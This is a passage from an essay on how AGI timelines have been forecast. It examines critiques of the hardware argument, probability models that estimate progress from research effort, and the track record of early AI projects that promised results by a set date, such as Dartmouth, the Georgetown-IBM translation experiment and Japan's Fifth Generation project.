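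Faster computers usually come with larger memories and disks, so they have more data to process, and many procedures take more than twice as long when the data doubles. If the work grows with the square of the data, a computer a thousand times faster with a thousand times as much data takes a thousand times as long to finish. Lanier added that the parts of a computer improve at different rates, so a fast processor waits for a slow disk. Large programs also accumulate old code that programmers are afraid to change. He called ordinary software brittle because one small error can stop the whole program.

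The psychologist Steven Pinker made the point more bluntly in 2008, when IEEE Spectrum asked prominent people about the Singularity. He wrote that processing power is not "pixie dust". He also saw "not the slightest reason" to believe in a coming singularity, and compared it to the domed cities and jet-packs imagined in his childhood. He was right about processing power, but few serious defenders of the hardware argument had claimed otherwise, and Kurzweil himself had said that hardware was not sufficient. Nor does the limit of processing power show that there is no reason to expect a singularity. Moravec had already described how extra power let programs learn from examples, which is at least a slight reason to expect one.

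In *One Half an Argument*, his reply to Lanier on the website Edge, Kurzweil didn't dispute that programmers improve more slowly than chips, but argued that intelligence may not need very much software. He estimated that the part of the human genome that specifies the brain contains about 23 million bytes of information, less than Microsoft Word. The finished brain contains vastly more because the genome describes how the brain grows, and the connections then organise themselves as the person interacts with the world.

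A short design can still be extremely hard to find. The number of possible 23-million-byte files has more than fifty million digits, so researchers face a combinatorial explosion too, and knowing the size of the brain's design doesn't help them find it. But Kurzweil was right about the general form of the solution. The code that defines a large language model is short compared with an office program, and nearly all of the model's abilities come from numbers set during training.

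Those abilities therefore did not depend on programmers getting better at writing large programs. Lanier had made fun of colleagues who hoped that a neural network would grow until it had an insight and rewrote its own operating system. Neural networks now write a great deal of working software, although people first had to develop better networks and better ways to train them. Ordinary programs are often still slow and bloated, so his complaint about them holds up well.

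Lanier's main claim was that he saw no evidence that Moore's law could overcome the problems of software "without additional unforeseen intellectual achievements". Whether events have proved him wrong depends on what counts as such an achievement. A defender of the hardware argument can say that neural networks are older than the microchip and finally received enough computing power. Lanier could answer that the transformer dates from 2017 and that nobody in 2000 had predicted it.

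### The complexity brake

In *The Singularity Isn't Near* (2011), Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and the computer scientist Mark Greaves argued that Kurzweil's date of 2045 would require brain science to accelerate enormously, but that understanding tends to slow down as it advances. They wrote that deeper study of a natural system usually requires more specialised knowledge and more complicated theories, in a passage that the economist Arnold Kling quotes in *The Complexity Brake*. They thought this "complexity brake" would be especially strong for the brain, where evolution has shaped each structure for its own purpose.

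AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn't Near* lays out the argument in steps:

1. Human-level AI needs software as well as hardware.
2. The software must come from a detailed scientific understanding of the brain, from copying brains, or from building something equivalent from scratch.
3. Brain science is advancing too slowly and irregularly to provide the understanding by 2045.
4. Copying a brain also requires knowing how its parts behave, and that knowledge is not growing exponentially.
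5. AI research is far from building an equivalent from scratch, is not improving exponentially, and meets the same complexity brake.

The fourth step is the most persuasive. Allen and Greaves illustrated it with an analogy to birds, which Big Think's *Reaching the Singularity* repeated. An engineer with a complete diagram of a bird's anatomy could not simulate its flight without also knowing how the parts work together. Sandberg and Bostrom's roadmap for brain emulation left the same gap.

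Kurzweil replied later the same month in MIT Technology Review, which had published the original essay. He repeated the argument from the genome and added that the brain is highly repetitive. If the same basic circuit occurs millions of times in the cortex, a scientist who understands one copy has understood a lot of the brain. He also complained that specialists underestimate progress because they focus on the next obstacle, and he denied that software stands still. One production-planning problem would have taken 82 years to solve with the computers and methods of 1988, but took about one minute in 2003. Faster processors contributed a factor of about 1,000 to this improvement of roughly 43 million times, and better algorithms contributed a factor of about 43,000.

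The planning example is impressive evidence that algorithms can improve quickly. But it measures how much faster computers became at a task they could already do in 1988. Like the trend in algorithmic progress for language models, it does not measure how quickly researchers discover how to do new things.

AI Impacts judged that Allen and Greaves had not given enough evidence to settle the matter, because calling research "slow" and its goal "far" doesn't show that it will miss a particular date unless someone measures both. That was a reasonable verdict at the time. In hindsight, the weak point is the fifth step, which the essay supported least. The systems that transformed AI came from building something new, with only loose inspiration from brain science.

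The complexity brake, if it exists, slows understanding. Allen and Greaves assumed that it would slow building equally, because they expected engineers to need a theory of what they were building. Developers of neural networks need to know how to train and test a network, but can leave the details of how it works for later. Researchers still can't explain most of what happens inside a large model, which fits the complexity brake quite well, yet the models have kept improving.

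### Trends and what keeps them going

David Deutsch objected to the reasoning behind the hardware argument. In his 2012 essay, he recalled seeing calendars on thousands of consecutive days with a year that began with "19". He was not surprised when the digits changed to "20", because he knew why the digits were what they were and therefore when the pattern would end. Without an explanation, he argued, nobody can know in what respect the future will be like the past, so a long run of observations alone is no ground for a prediction.

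Lanier (2000), in *Postscript Re: Ray Kurzweil*, raised a similar doubt about Kurzweil's charts. He questioned whether the exponential trends were models that could predict anything or only lines through milestones that somebody had picked. It is easy to draw a chart of milestones that shows progress speeding up, because people remember more of the recent ones.

Taken literally, Deutsch's standard is too strict. An insurer can forecast how many customers will die next year without knowing why each of them will. But the insurer has reason to think that next year's customers will resemble this year's, and would revise the forecast after news of an epidemic. Similarly, engineers know how they make transistors smaller and why customers pay for it, so they also know that the shrinking must stop before a transistor is smaller than an atom. The growth of computing power therefore has a fair explanation,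 but in 2012 the only explanation for the step from computing power to general intelligence was the comparison with the brain.

Deutsch's own forecast, that AI would make no progress towards AGI without a philosophical breakthrough, did not meet his standard any better. Language models have since learned to write software and prove theorems that mathematicians had left unproved, without such a breakthrough. He could reply that these abilities are not the creative kind he meant, but then his claim needs a test that could show it is false.

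The roboticist Rodney Brooks, a co-founder of iRobot, argued in 2017 that exponential growth can end because it reaches a physical limit or because people stop wanting more. An iPod music player costing about $400 held 10 gigabytes in 2002 and 160 gigabytes in 2007, which is four doublings in five years. Had capacity then doubled every year, an iPod would have held about 160,000 gigabytes by 2017. The largest iPhone on sale that year held 256 gigabytes. Memory had continued to get cheaper, but hardly anyone needed to carry so much music.

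Brooks then applied this to deep learning. He wrote that its success had been thirty years in the making and was an isolated event, and that more such events might come, but no law determines how often. He was right to warn that a single jump didn't establish a trend, but had much less reason to treat it as a one-off. His account gave readers the wrong impression of the following years, when developers obtained one large improvement after another from the same family of methods.

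Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, returned to Dreyfus's tree in *Why AI Is Harder Than We Think* (2021). The first of the four fallacies she describes is the belief that narrow intelligence lies on a continuum with general intelligence, so that any advance on a specific task counts as a step towards AGI. People had described Deep Blue, IBM's quiz-playing system Watson, and GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI released in 2020, as such steps. She argued that the obstacle to all such claims is common sense, the huge store of ordinary knowledge that people use without noticing.

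Looking back from 2026, her examples turned out differently. Deep Blue's chess chips led to almost nothing outside chess, so calling the match a step towards general intelligence was the kind of mistake she describes. But developers enlarged and retrained models of GPT-3's type, and these now do a wide range of work that requires a good deal of common sense. GPT-3 had given some sign of this, since it could translate, answer questions and write simple code without a separate program for each task, while Deep Blue could not even play draughts. A narrow success is better evidence of progress towards general intelligence when the same system, or the same method with little change, also succeeds at tasks its builders didn't have in mind. That doesn't settle how much further language models can go, and critics have since raised objections specific to them.

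### Wrong, or only unproven?

Most of these critics made two claims that are easy to confuse. They predicted that computers would not do a certain thing, or not for a very long time, and they objected that supporters of the hardware argument had not shown that computers would do it.

Most of the critics' empirical claims have held up poorly. Dreyfus was wrong that digital computers could not cope with natural language, Lighthill was wrong about handwriting, and AI has made a great deal of progress without the philosophical breakthrough Deutsch called for. Allen and Greaves were more moderate, allowing that a singularity "might one day occur" and denying only that it was near. It is not yet 2045, but their reasons for doubting that a singularity would arrive by then look much weaker now than they did in 2011.

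The criticisms of the argument have held up much better. If a blind search has ten options at each step, a computer a thousand times faster can still look only three steps further ahead. Early success still doesn't show how much work remains, and there still has to be a reason to expect a trend to continue. Later achievements can't refute these points, because a bad argument can have a true conclusion. For example, Simon's 1957 prediction about chess came true thirty years late, but he had not given a good reason for it when he made it.

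For the same reason, such criticism doesn't settle how likely AGI is by a given date. Concluding that something won't happen because nobody has shown that it will is also a mistake. The 1963 anthology that Dreyfus attacked stated that nobody had produced any evidence of an insurmountable obstacle to human-level AI. Dreyfus rewrote the passage as the boast of a fifteenth-century alchemist, since nobody had proved the philosopher's stone impossible either. Papert made the same complaint about Dreyfus, and each side had indeed treated the other's lack of proof as evidence for its own view.

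Both sides needed to estimate how hard the remaining problems were, but neither had a way to do it. Optimists often pointed instead to the talent and money that had gone into the search.

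## Does it help to know that people are working on a problem?

In a 2006 blog post, the roboticist Alan Winfield compared the hope for human-level AI with building a cathedral, where good materials and skilled craftsmen are not enough if nobody has a design. The comparison is a little unfair, because finding the design is a large part of AI researchers' job. But it raises the right question of how much the presence of researchers improves the chance that somebody will find it.

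In a later article for the website Robohub, Winfield doubted that a machine could match an adult's intelligence by 2029, partly because he knew of no very large project that was tackling all the difficult problems together. One candidate, Robot Companions, had been shortlisted for a ten-year European grant but did not win it. This is consistent with his earlier position, because a hard problem almost certainly won't be solved unless people work on it, but even the work of thousands may not be enough.

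### Effort and yield

A simple model separates what a count of researchers can show from what it can't. Let E be the effort in researcher-years, and let y be the yield, meaning the average number of solutions per researcher-year (a tiny fraction for any hard problem). If solutions turn up at random at that rate, then

chance of a solution = 1 − e^(−yE)

Suppose 1,000 researchers work on a problem for ten years, so E is 10,000 researcher-years. If the problem takes 5,000 researcher-years on average, they have an 86% chance of solving it. If it takes 100,000, their chance is about 10%, and if it takes ten million, it is 0.1%. Hiring another 1,000 people helps in every case, but raises the last figure only to 0.2%. When Altman or Amodei says that people are working on the remaining problems, listeners learn something about how much effort is going into them (E), but not how much they require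 (y).

The number of people working on a problem can also overstate the useful effort. *Solving Problems of Unknown Difficulty* (Wu, 2026) models someone who divides a fixed amount of effort among several approaches without knowing which are good. Only effort on a good approach can succeed, at a rate that depends on how hard the problem is. A thousand people working on the same bad approach therefore add nothing, and they may take a long time to notice, because repeated failure could also mean that the problem is hard. The best strategy in the model alternates between trying new approaches and returning to abandoned ones. Most AI researchers gave up on neural networks, for example, and later returned to them.

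A defender of the effort argument can answer that when many able people work on a problem, it is probably tractable, because researchers choose their problems and investors choose which researchers to fund. This is partly right, but a large prize can also attract people to a problem they are unlikely to solve. If AGI were worth $10 trillion to whoever built it first, a 1% chance of success would justify spending up to $100 billion. Heavy investment therefore shows that somebody thinks the gamble is worthwhile, which is a much weaker belief than expecting to win.

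### When nobody knows how hard the problem is

The effort argument does best when nobody has any idea of the yield. Owen Cotton-Barratt, writing for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, considered problems such as building an economical fusion reactor, where people don't know even to the nearest factor of ten how much work remains. Someone who knows nothing about the scale of a problem should think that doubling the total effort has the same chance of success whether the work so far amounts to one year or a hundred. Distributions with this property are called Pareto distributions. In the simplest of them, if a problem is unsolved after effort n, the probability that it will still be unsolved when total effort reaches x is

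n / x

If a problem has been open for sixty years, the probability that it will still be open after another ten, measured by calendar time, is 60/70, or 86%. That leaves a 14% chance that it will be solved in that decade. But if the field is growing so fast that the next ten years will bring as much work as the last sixty, measuring by work instead of years raises the chance to 50%, because the work done so far will be half the total. Growth of about 7% a year is enough for this.

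It helps to know that people are working on a problem, particularly when far more of them are working on it than before, as is the case with AI. Luke Muehlhauser, who studied AI forecasts for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy in 2016, noted that the field had received very little investment for most of its history. He cited the computer scientist Stuart Russell's remark that industry had probably put more into AI in five years than governments had since the field began. A forecaster who counts only the years since 1956 misses this growth in investment.

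But the formula easily produces implausibly high probabilities. If most of the earlier money came from governments, cumulative spending more than doubled in Russell's five years, and every open problem in AI should have had a better than even chance of being solved in that time. If a company doubles its staff every year, its cumulative effort also roughly doubles every year, so the formula gives any problem the company takes up a 97% chance of being solved within five years. That would include problems with no solution, because, as Cotton-Barratt points out, a Pareto distribution assumes that the problem is solvable.

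There are several reasonable ways to model ignorance about a problem's difficulty, and they give different chances of success. The general formula is (n/x)^α, where α controls how quickly the chance of continued failure falls as effort grows. Cotton-Barratt sees no obvious way to work out α in advance. If α is one half instead of one, the chance of success from doubling the effort drops from 50% to 29%. He also offers a model for people who can give a lower and upper bound. Suppose a problem is expected to take between 1,000 and ten million researcher-years, with each tenfold step in that range equally likely. After 100,000 researcher-years without success, two steps remain, and doubling the effort gives only a 15% chance.

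The formula also gives every unsolved problem some chance of being solved today, even when researchers can see that they are nowhere near a solution. Benja Fallenstein and Alex Mennen, who applied the Pareto distribution to AGI, avoided this by predicting a different event. According to MIRI's *New Paper*, an announcement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, they tried to predict when people would have a clear idea of how much further progress AGI requires. They compare this to predicting when a plane starts taxiing to the runway, not when it takes off.

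### Counting failures since 1956

Tom Davidson, an analyst at Open Philanthropy, developed this approach much further. In *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (2021), he imagines someone who went into isolation in 1956 and was told only, once a year, how much time, labour and compute had been spent on AI and that AGI had still not arrived. He asks what that person should expect.

He starts with Laplace's rule of succession, which treats each year as a trial with a fixed but unknown chance of success and initially assumes that every value of that chance is equally likely. After 64 failed years, the rule gives a chance of 1 in 66 for the next year and 20% for the sixteen years to 2036. But it would have given AGI a 50% chance in the first year of research and 91% within the first ten, which is absurd for such an ambitious project. The answer also depends on the length of a trial. If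 each trial lasts two years, the chance for the first decade is 83%, and if each lasts a month, it is 99%.

Davidson's solution is to choose a sensible chance for the first year and let the failures reduce it from there. If that chance is 1 in N, then on his preferred settings the chance of success in the next m years, after n years of failure, is

m / (N + n + m − 1)

With N at 300, n at 64 and m at 16, this is 16/379, or 4.2%. In effect, Davidson adds 299 imaginary years of failure to the 64 real ones. With N at 1, there are no imaginary years and the formula matches the scale-free one. Because the imaginary years far outnumber the real ones, the result depends mainly on his choice of N.

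Of the comparable cases he considered, he found the most informative to be ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field is trying to develop. He listed 11 successes, with a median time to completion of 75 years. After allowing for the failures missing from this list, he took 1 in 300 as a conservative estimate of the chance of success in the first year, and gave 1 in 50 as an optimistic one. This is a respectable version of the effort argument, since AGI belongs in the group only because a serious field is trying to build it.

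Davidson also checked what the same reasoning would imply for other fields. If ten fields are each trying to build a transformative technology, and each has a 1 in 50 chance of succeeding every year, the world should get about two such technologies a decade. He expected fewer than 0.5 a decade. The check is rough but worth making, because anyone who thinks that effort makes success likely should be willing to say the same about other well-staffed fields.

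Davidson then repeated the calculation with researcher-years and with compute in place of calendar years. A trial became a 1% increase in total researcher-years so far, or in the compute used for the largest training run. He put the growth in researchers at about 11% a year, and compute was growing faster, so both versions included more trials before 2036. The table shows his estimates of the chance of AGI by that year. The last column leaves out failures before 2000, when computers with roughly the power of a brain first became affordable.

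| What counts as a trial | Low | Central | High | High, counting from 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar year | 1% | 4% | 9% | 12% |
| Researcher-years | 2% | 8% | 15% | 25% |
| Compute | 2% | 15% | 22% | 28% |

His overall estimate was 8% by 2036, with a range of 1% to 18%, and 20% by 2100. Changing the unit moves the central estimate from 4% to 15%, and the history of failure can't show which unit is right.

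A reader commenting on *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"*, an explanation of the model on LessWrong, called the model "useless" because AI research has no clear first trial, let alone one with a sensible probability. Davidson had partly answered this by pointing out that the trials are a convenience, and that the same results follow from a smooth distribution over the total effort AGI requires. But somebody still has to choose that distribution, and he described all of his arguments about how to choose it as fairly weak.

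His conclusion that decades of failure are not a strong reason for pessimism doesn't depend much on these choices. If the first year's chance was 1 in 300, 64 years of failure reduce the yearly chance only to 1 in 364. Anyone who gave AGI much less than a 5% chance by 2036 must either have expected from the start that it would take centuries or have had another kind of evidence.

The model excludes evidence about how close AGI is and how fast it is approaching. Davidson calculated that if AGI had not arrived by 2025, his estimate for 2036 should fall from 8% to 4.6%. It had not arrived, so somebody who relied only on the model would think AGI by 2036 less likely today than in 2021. Yet language models improved enormously in those years, which the model counts only as further years of failure, like any in the 1970s. Davidson acknowledged that some people regard the excluded evidence as the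 most important available, and by now it is hard to disagree with them.

### What more effort has bought

Davidson considered mathematical conjectures the least relevant comparison, but they have the best data. Bergal's *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time* reports that AI Impacts collected conjectures mentioned on Wikipedia in 2014 and checked in 2020 which ones mathematicians had settled. The share still open falls exponentially, with a half-life of 117 years. This implies that an open conjecture has about a 6% chance of being settled in any given decade, however old it is. The scale-free formula gives a sixty-year-old problem a 14% chance of being settled in the next decade and a five-year-old problem a 67% chance. On this evidence, both estimates are too high.

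The sample is far from ideal. People may be more likely to remember an old conjecture if somebody solved it, while others become famous because they are hard. The figures also predate the use of AI on such problems. (In August 2026, as Quanta Magazine (2026) reported, OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had solved three more of the problems left by the mathematician Paul Erdős.)

*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) estimates that doubling the density of a computer chip takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. Chip density kept doubling at the same pace, so each researcher's contribution fell by about 7% a year. Moore's law, Armstrong and Sotala's best example of grind, was regular partly because the industry kept adding researchers. American crop yields similarly grew by a steady 1.5% a year while research effort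 rose at least sixfold.

If the yield of research on a hard problem in AI falls over time, the simple model with a constant yield overestimates progress. A team of fixed size whose yield falls by 7% every year will never accomplish more than about fourteen years' worth of work at its present rate. The field would have to grow just to maintain its chances of solving the problem.

Other economists dispute the finding. Alston and Pardey (2022), in *Are Ideas Really Getting Harder to Find?*, argue that it depends on defining ideas so that a constant flow produces constant percentage growth. By that standard, a plant breeder who adds the same weight of grain to the harvest every year seems to get steadily worse, because that weight is a smaller share of a larger crop. Asterisk's *Ideas Aren't Getting Harder to Find* describes work by Teresa Fort and colleagues, who counted patents instead. The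 average American firm in their data produced about 50% more patents per research dollar than in 1977, though the figures vary too much to establish an increase. It also produced three times as many breakthrough patents, which differ from earlier patents but resemble later ones.

Patent counts show that paid researchers reliably invent something, but this doesn't support the effort argument, which depends on their inventing one particular thing. A laboratory can produce useful inventions for decades without finding that one.

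### Several problems and several routes

The number of missing solutions matters as much as the difficulty of each. Suppose AGI requires solutions to five problems, and researchers have an 80% chance of solving each one by some date. If the outcomes are independent, the chance of solving all five is 0.8^5, or about 33%. A person could therefore be optimistic about every problem and still expect AGI to arrive after that date.

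Alternative routes have the opposite effect and raise the overall chance of success. If there are three independent routes to AGI, each with a 30% chance of working, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.7^3, or about 66%. A person could therefore think that each route will probably fail, but that at least one will probably work.

Both results assume that the problems or routes are independent. If a single breakthrough would solve all five problems, the chance of solving them all is close to 80%. If all three routes share the same obstacle, three are hardly better than one. Anyone arguing from the number of problems or routes therefore needs to explain what they have in common.

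Splitting a goal into parts can make it look closer. Davidson tried a version of his model in which AGI requires several independent achievements, while keeping the chance of success in the first hundred years fixed. His estimate for 2036 rose from 4.2% to 5.4% with two achievements and 6.9% with a hundred. Needing many achievements makes early success very unlikely, so more of the fixed probability has to come from later decades. The model also assumes nothing about how many achievements are still missing. Someone who can name five unsolved problems has some of that information, and so has a better reason to multiply together the chances of solving each one.

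*Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, 2023), an entry in an Open Philanthropy contest, is the most elaborate example of such multiplication. Ari Allyn-Feuer directed AI products at the drug company GSK, and Ted Sanders was a research engineer at OpenAI. They listed ten things that must happen and estimated the chance of each, assuming the earlier ones had happened.

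| What must happen by 2043 | Chance |
|---|---|
| Researchers invent the algorithms | 60% |
| AI systems learn faster than people do | 40% |
| Running them costs less than $25 an hour per human equivalent | 16% |
| Companies build cheap, capable robots in large numbers | 60% |
| Production of chips and power expands massively | 46% |
| Regulation does not derail progress | 70% |
| AI itself does not cause a delay | 90% |
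| Wars do not derail progress | 70% |
| Pandemics do not derail progress | 90% |
| Severe depressions do not derail progress | 95% |

The product, 0.4%, is a forecast for a very demanding outcome, in which machines do most human work, including physical work, at the cost of human labor and on a huge scale. AGI that only had to match people at mental work would not need robots and might not need to be cheap. The two software steps have a combined probability of 24%, which is not extreme.

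Even this sceptical estimate rests partly on the effort argument. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders wrote that no one knows how to do the first step, but they gave it a 60% chance because "progress is promising and effort is accelerating".

The step about running costs lowers the result most. Without it, the product would be 2.5%. The paper estimates the brain's computing power at 10^20 to 10^21 operations a second, with a wide margin of error. That is at least a million times Moravec's estimate. The paper also predicts that hardware will become at most about a hundred times more efficient within fifteen years. Using Moravec's figure in the same method would give a very different answer.

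Allyn-Feuer and Sanders admitted that multiplying ten probabilities is "almost fated to produce low odds". They said the method would be unfair if they had overlooked parallel routes or judged later steps without assuming that earlier ones had succeeded, but denied doing either. They argued that their steps were generic and did not presuppose any particular algorithm. They had also raised their estimates for chip factories and power stations to reflect a world already on its way to AGI.

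One commenter on *Transformative AGI by 2043 is less than 1% likely*, the Effective Altruism Forum version of the essay, argued that the first step already included many ways a complicated project could go wrong in practice. They said later steps then lowered the estimate for algorithms that work but take unrealistically long to learn. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders replied that the first step's 60% referred to algorithms able to learn nearly any human task with realistic amounts of time and compute. If so, the second step seems to count some of the same failures again.

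The exchange about later steps, on whether AI would speed up the building of factories and power stations, was more evenly matched. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders thought it would be "putting the cart before the horse" to assume help from a technology that didn't exist yet, and would allow only for help from its less capable predecessors. Their critic answered that those predecessors would already be doing much of the research. The critic's argument is stronger, because the same advances would make several steps easier at once. For example, if computation is cheaper, fewer new factories are needed.

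Small changes of this kind compound. The geometric mean of the chances in the table is about 58%. Raising it to 80% would bring the product to 11%, and raising it to 90% would bring the product to 35%. The method is useful for showing which steps somebody doubts, but the final figure is too sensitive to the individual estimates to trust much.

### Evidence about the yield

A defender of the effort argument needs evidence that work on the particular problem is making progress. Partial results are the most obvious evidence, but they vary a lot in value. By 1993 mathematicians had verified Fermat's Last Theorem for every exponent up to four million, but infinitely many remained, so this did little to prove the general case. Ken Ribet showed in 1986 that the theorem would follow from a conjecture about elliptic curves, and Andrew Wiles completed a proof by that route eight years later. Ribet's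 result was far more valuable because it replaced the problem with one that mathematicians had a better idea how to attack. Cotton-Barratt warns that one part of a problem may contain nearly all of the difficulty, so solving the other parts may hardly help.

A steady rate of progress is better still, if the measure really leads to the goal. Davidson agrees that his own method is not worth using when people can measure what fraction of the progress they have made, as they can with the number of transistors on a chip. There is no agreed measure of this sort for AGI, but forecasters can list the abilities current systems lack and watch how quickly the list gets shorter. Muehlhauser used such reasoning in 2016 to predict confidently that no machine would be able to do nearly all human jobs within ten years. He was right, though he also said he had never seen anyone base such a forecast on much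 more than gut feeling.

Quick feedback lets the same people make more attempts. Suppose each new idea has a 1 in 1,000 chance of working. A team that tests 500 ideas a year has a 39% chance of success in its first year, while a team of the same size that needs a year for each test has a 0.1% chance. Fast tests also reduce the confusion in Wu's model, since researchers who have tried many approaches are less likely to mistake a bad idea for a hard problem. This favours work on software, where a computer can check the answers, over work on skills that take months to become apparent.

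People cite success on similar problems more often than any other evidence, and it is also the easiest evidence to select unfairly. Davidson recognised that his 11 technologies were all successes. A fair sample would also include well-funded projects that failed to deliver what they promised.

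## What happened to large projects that promised solutions by a date?

AI research has produced many failures to compare with Davidson's 11 successes. The most useful for judging the effort argument are projects whose organisers set a deadline, because anyone can check whether they met it. The project plans also show which parts of the work the organisers considered routine.

### Ten people for two months

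In *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence*, McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues (1955) suggested that ten people spend two months of the following summer at Dartmouth College in New Hampshire trying to make machines use language, form concepts, solve problems and improve themselves. The proposal rested on the conjecture that people could describe every feature of intelligence precisely enough for a machine to simulate it. The organisers wrote that the major obstacle was "our inability to write programs taking full advantage of what we have", rather than slow hardware.

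The organisers promised "a significant advance" on at least one of these problems, which is much less than a thinking machine. Armstrong and colleagues found the plan careful and thought it would have looked like the most reliable forecast available in 1955. The organisers had often turned a complicated problem into a simple model and then into a working machine, and language looked like another problem of that kind. But the IBM 701, a leading computer of the time, had 73,728 bits of memory, so anyone who expected such machines to think was assuming that most of the brain's activity was unnecessary for thought.

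The Dartmouth summer meeting hardly tested its plan. John McCarthy recalled in *The Dartmouth Conference* (1987) that the organisers asked the Rockefeller Foundation for $15,000 and received $7,500, too late for most people to change their summer plans. Some invitees never came, and most of the others made short visits that did not all overlap. The participants did "no real joint work" and produced no report. Allen Newell, Herbert Simon and Cliff Shaw brought results from a program that proved theorems in logic, and Arthur Samuel had a program that learned to play draughts, but both projects had started elsewhere. The meeting led indirectly to a geometry program and to Lisp, which was the main programming language of AI for decades.

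Simon and Newell set more definite dates the following year. Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) reprints long extracts from their lecture. They based their predictions on existing programs and "the speed with which research in this field is progressing", though they admitted that successful examples were still very few. They made the predictions about chess, mathematics and music that Dreyfus attacked, and also expected most psychological theories to take the form of computer programs, or qualitative statements about programs, within ten years. Psychologists never adopted programs so widely. In mathematics, a computer did prove the Robbins conjecture, a 1930s algebra problem, but not until 1996.

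In an email published in Rapaport and Simon (1998), Simon defended the predictions as "a highly successful exercise in futurology" and said he would make them again for the same reasons. That description is generous, because the forecasts came with a ten-year deadline, though he was right about much of what computers would eventually do.

Other pioneers gradually became more cautious. Minsky wrote in 1967 that people would substantially solve the problem of creating AI "within a generation". By 1982, according to American Heritage (2001), he called it "one of the hardest science has ever undertaken". The mathematician I. J. Good guessed in 1962 that an intelligence explosion would come in 1978, and by 1970 he expected an ultraintelligent machine around 1994, give or take ten years. *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?* (Muehlhauser, 2016) also quotes a 1977 remark by McCarthy that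 AI needed "1.7 Einsteins and 0.3 of the Manhattan Project", with the Einsteins first, and that it would take between five and 500 years.

### Translating Russian

On 7 January 1954, at IBM's headquarters in New York, a computer translated more than sixty Russian sentences into English. Léon Dostert of Georgetown University, who organised the experiment with IBM, predicted that machines might translate in important fields and several languages "five, perhaps three years hence". IBM's press release, *701 Translator* (1954), called the demonstration an "unqualified success". Plumb (1954) reported in the New York Times that IBM's Cuthbert Hurd expected to have a machine designed especially for translation within three to five years.

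*The Georgetown-IBM experiment demonstrated in January 1954* (Hutchins, 2004) explains how the program worked. Its dictionary held 250 Russian words, stems and endings, each with at most two English equivalents and a set of numerical codes. The codes triggered one of six rules. One rule reversed the order of two words, as in *gyeneral mayor*, the Russian for "major general". When the computer found code 110 on *mayor*, it checked the preceding word for code 21, found it on *gyeneral* and printed the two words in reverse order. Other rules chose between two meanings by checking the code on a neighbouring word or ending.

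Dostert estimated that scientific and technical writing in general might need as many as a hundred rules. The remaining work therefore looked laborious but routine. Linguists would write about ninety more rules and extend the dictionary, and engineers would build a better machine.

But the linguists had picked the sentences to suit the vocabulary. In ordinary text the choices multiply, and a twenty-word sentence with two possible translations for each word has more than a million versions. A rule that checks the next word can't settle most of these choices, and every new dictionary entry may add more.

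Twelve years later, a committee appointed to advise three US government agencies examined the results. Its report, ALPAC (1966), printed machine translations of a Russian article on space biology. The Air Force's system listed "onion/bow" among the plants, because the Russian word *luk* means both, and translated serotonin as "gray-fineness". A version of Georgetown's system translated the Russian for guinea pigs as "maritime piglets". Scientists who read uncorrected machine translations in physics took 21% longer than readers of human translations, and their comprehension was 29% lower. Machine translation corrected by people cost $36 per thousand Russian words, while contract translators charged $33.

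The committee thought it "very unlikely" that anyone would achieve machine translation quickly. Victor Yngve, who led the work at MIT, agreed with its view of the existing systems but was convinced that fully automatic translation would come one day. He wrote that it required "considerable basic knowledge" that researchers lacked, and that nobody could say how soon they would have it. He also expected advances in computers to make translation cheap once it was possible.

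ALPAC put government spending at about $20 million over ten years. Hutchins (1996), in *ALPAC*, argues that $12–13 million is more accurate, because ALPAC's figure includes computer equipment and other research. He also objects that the committee compared general systems, two of them still experimental, with a demonstration built for a few chosen sentences. The report's harsh reputation is partly undeserved, since Nelson (1967) wrote in *Science* that the sponsors had already been cutting funds for four or five years.

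The method that eventually worked needed no rules of Dostert's kind. Suppose that a Russian sentence r has many possible English translations. A statistical system looks for the English sentence e with the highest value of

P(e) × P(r | e)

The first factor is the probability of meeting e in English, which the computer estimates from a large collection of English text. The second is the probability that e would be translated into Russian as r, which it estimates from documents in both languages. With enough text, the system will choose "wheat, peas and onions" over "wheat, peas and bows" without anyone writing a rule about *luk*.

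The mathematician Warren Weaver suggested a statistical approach to machine translation in 1949. According to Brown (1990), who worked on the method with colleagues at IBM, researchers abandoned the idea for theoretical reasons, but the true obstacles were weak computers and a shortage of machine-readable text. By 1990, computers were about 100,000 times as fast as in 1950, and large collections of text were easy to obtain. Google offered statistical translation to the public in 2006 and began replacing it with neural networks in 2016.

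This history supports the hardware argument more than critics usually admit. Statistical translation was an old idea that needed faster machines, and computers turned out not to need to "understand" a text first, as Yngve had required, to translate it usefully. The history supports Dostert's kind of forecast much less, because nobody could have predicted from the number of linguists writing rules in 1954 when somebody would return to statistics.

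Machine translation now rivals professional work in several languages. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) placed human translations in the top-ranked group for only six of 15 language pairs. *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation* (Popov, Negodin and colleagues, 2026) gave 13 professional linguists unlimited time to compare English-to-Russian translations from 2024. They spent about six minutes on each passage, up from 34 seconds in the original evaluation, and found that the best systems may have surpassed the human translator in accuracy but still produced less fluent translations.

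Translation systems still get some easy-looking sentences wrong. *Last Translation Benchmark* (Zouhar, Bafna and colleagues, 2026) contains 3,456 examples chosen because leading systems struggle with them. In one, two new nurses share the men's world record for 100 metres. Three leading systems used a feminine Czech word for the nurses, although only men can hold that record. Translation isn't a solved problem, but these errors are much subtler than "maritime piglets".

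### Logic machines in Tokyo

In 1982, Japan's trade ministry launched the Fifth Generation project, a ten-year plan that promised advances in both hardware and software. Kazuhiro Fuchi led the work at a new institute in Tokyo, and the government spent about 54 billion yen (roughly $400 million) on it. The planners wanted "knowledge information processing systems" that could converse in ordinary language and draw on large stores of facts. Their early targets included translation with a 100,000-word vocabulary and 90% accuracy, with people correcting the rest.

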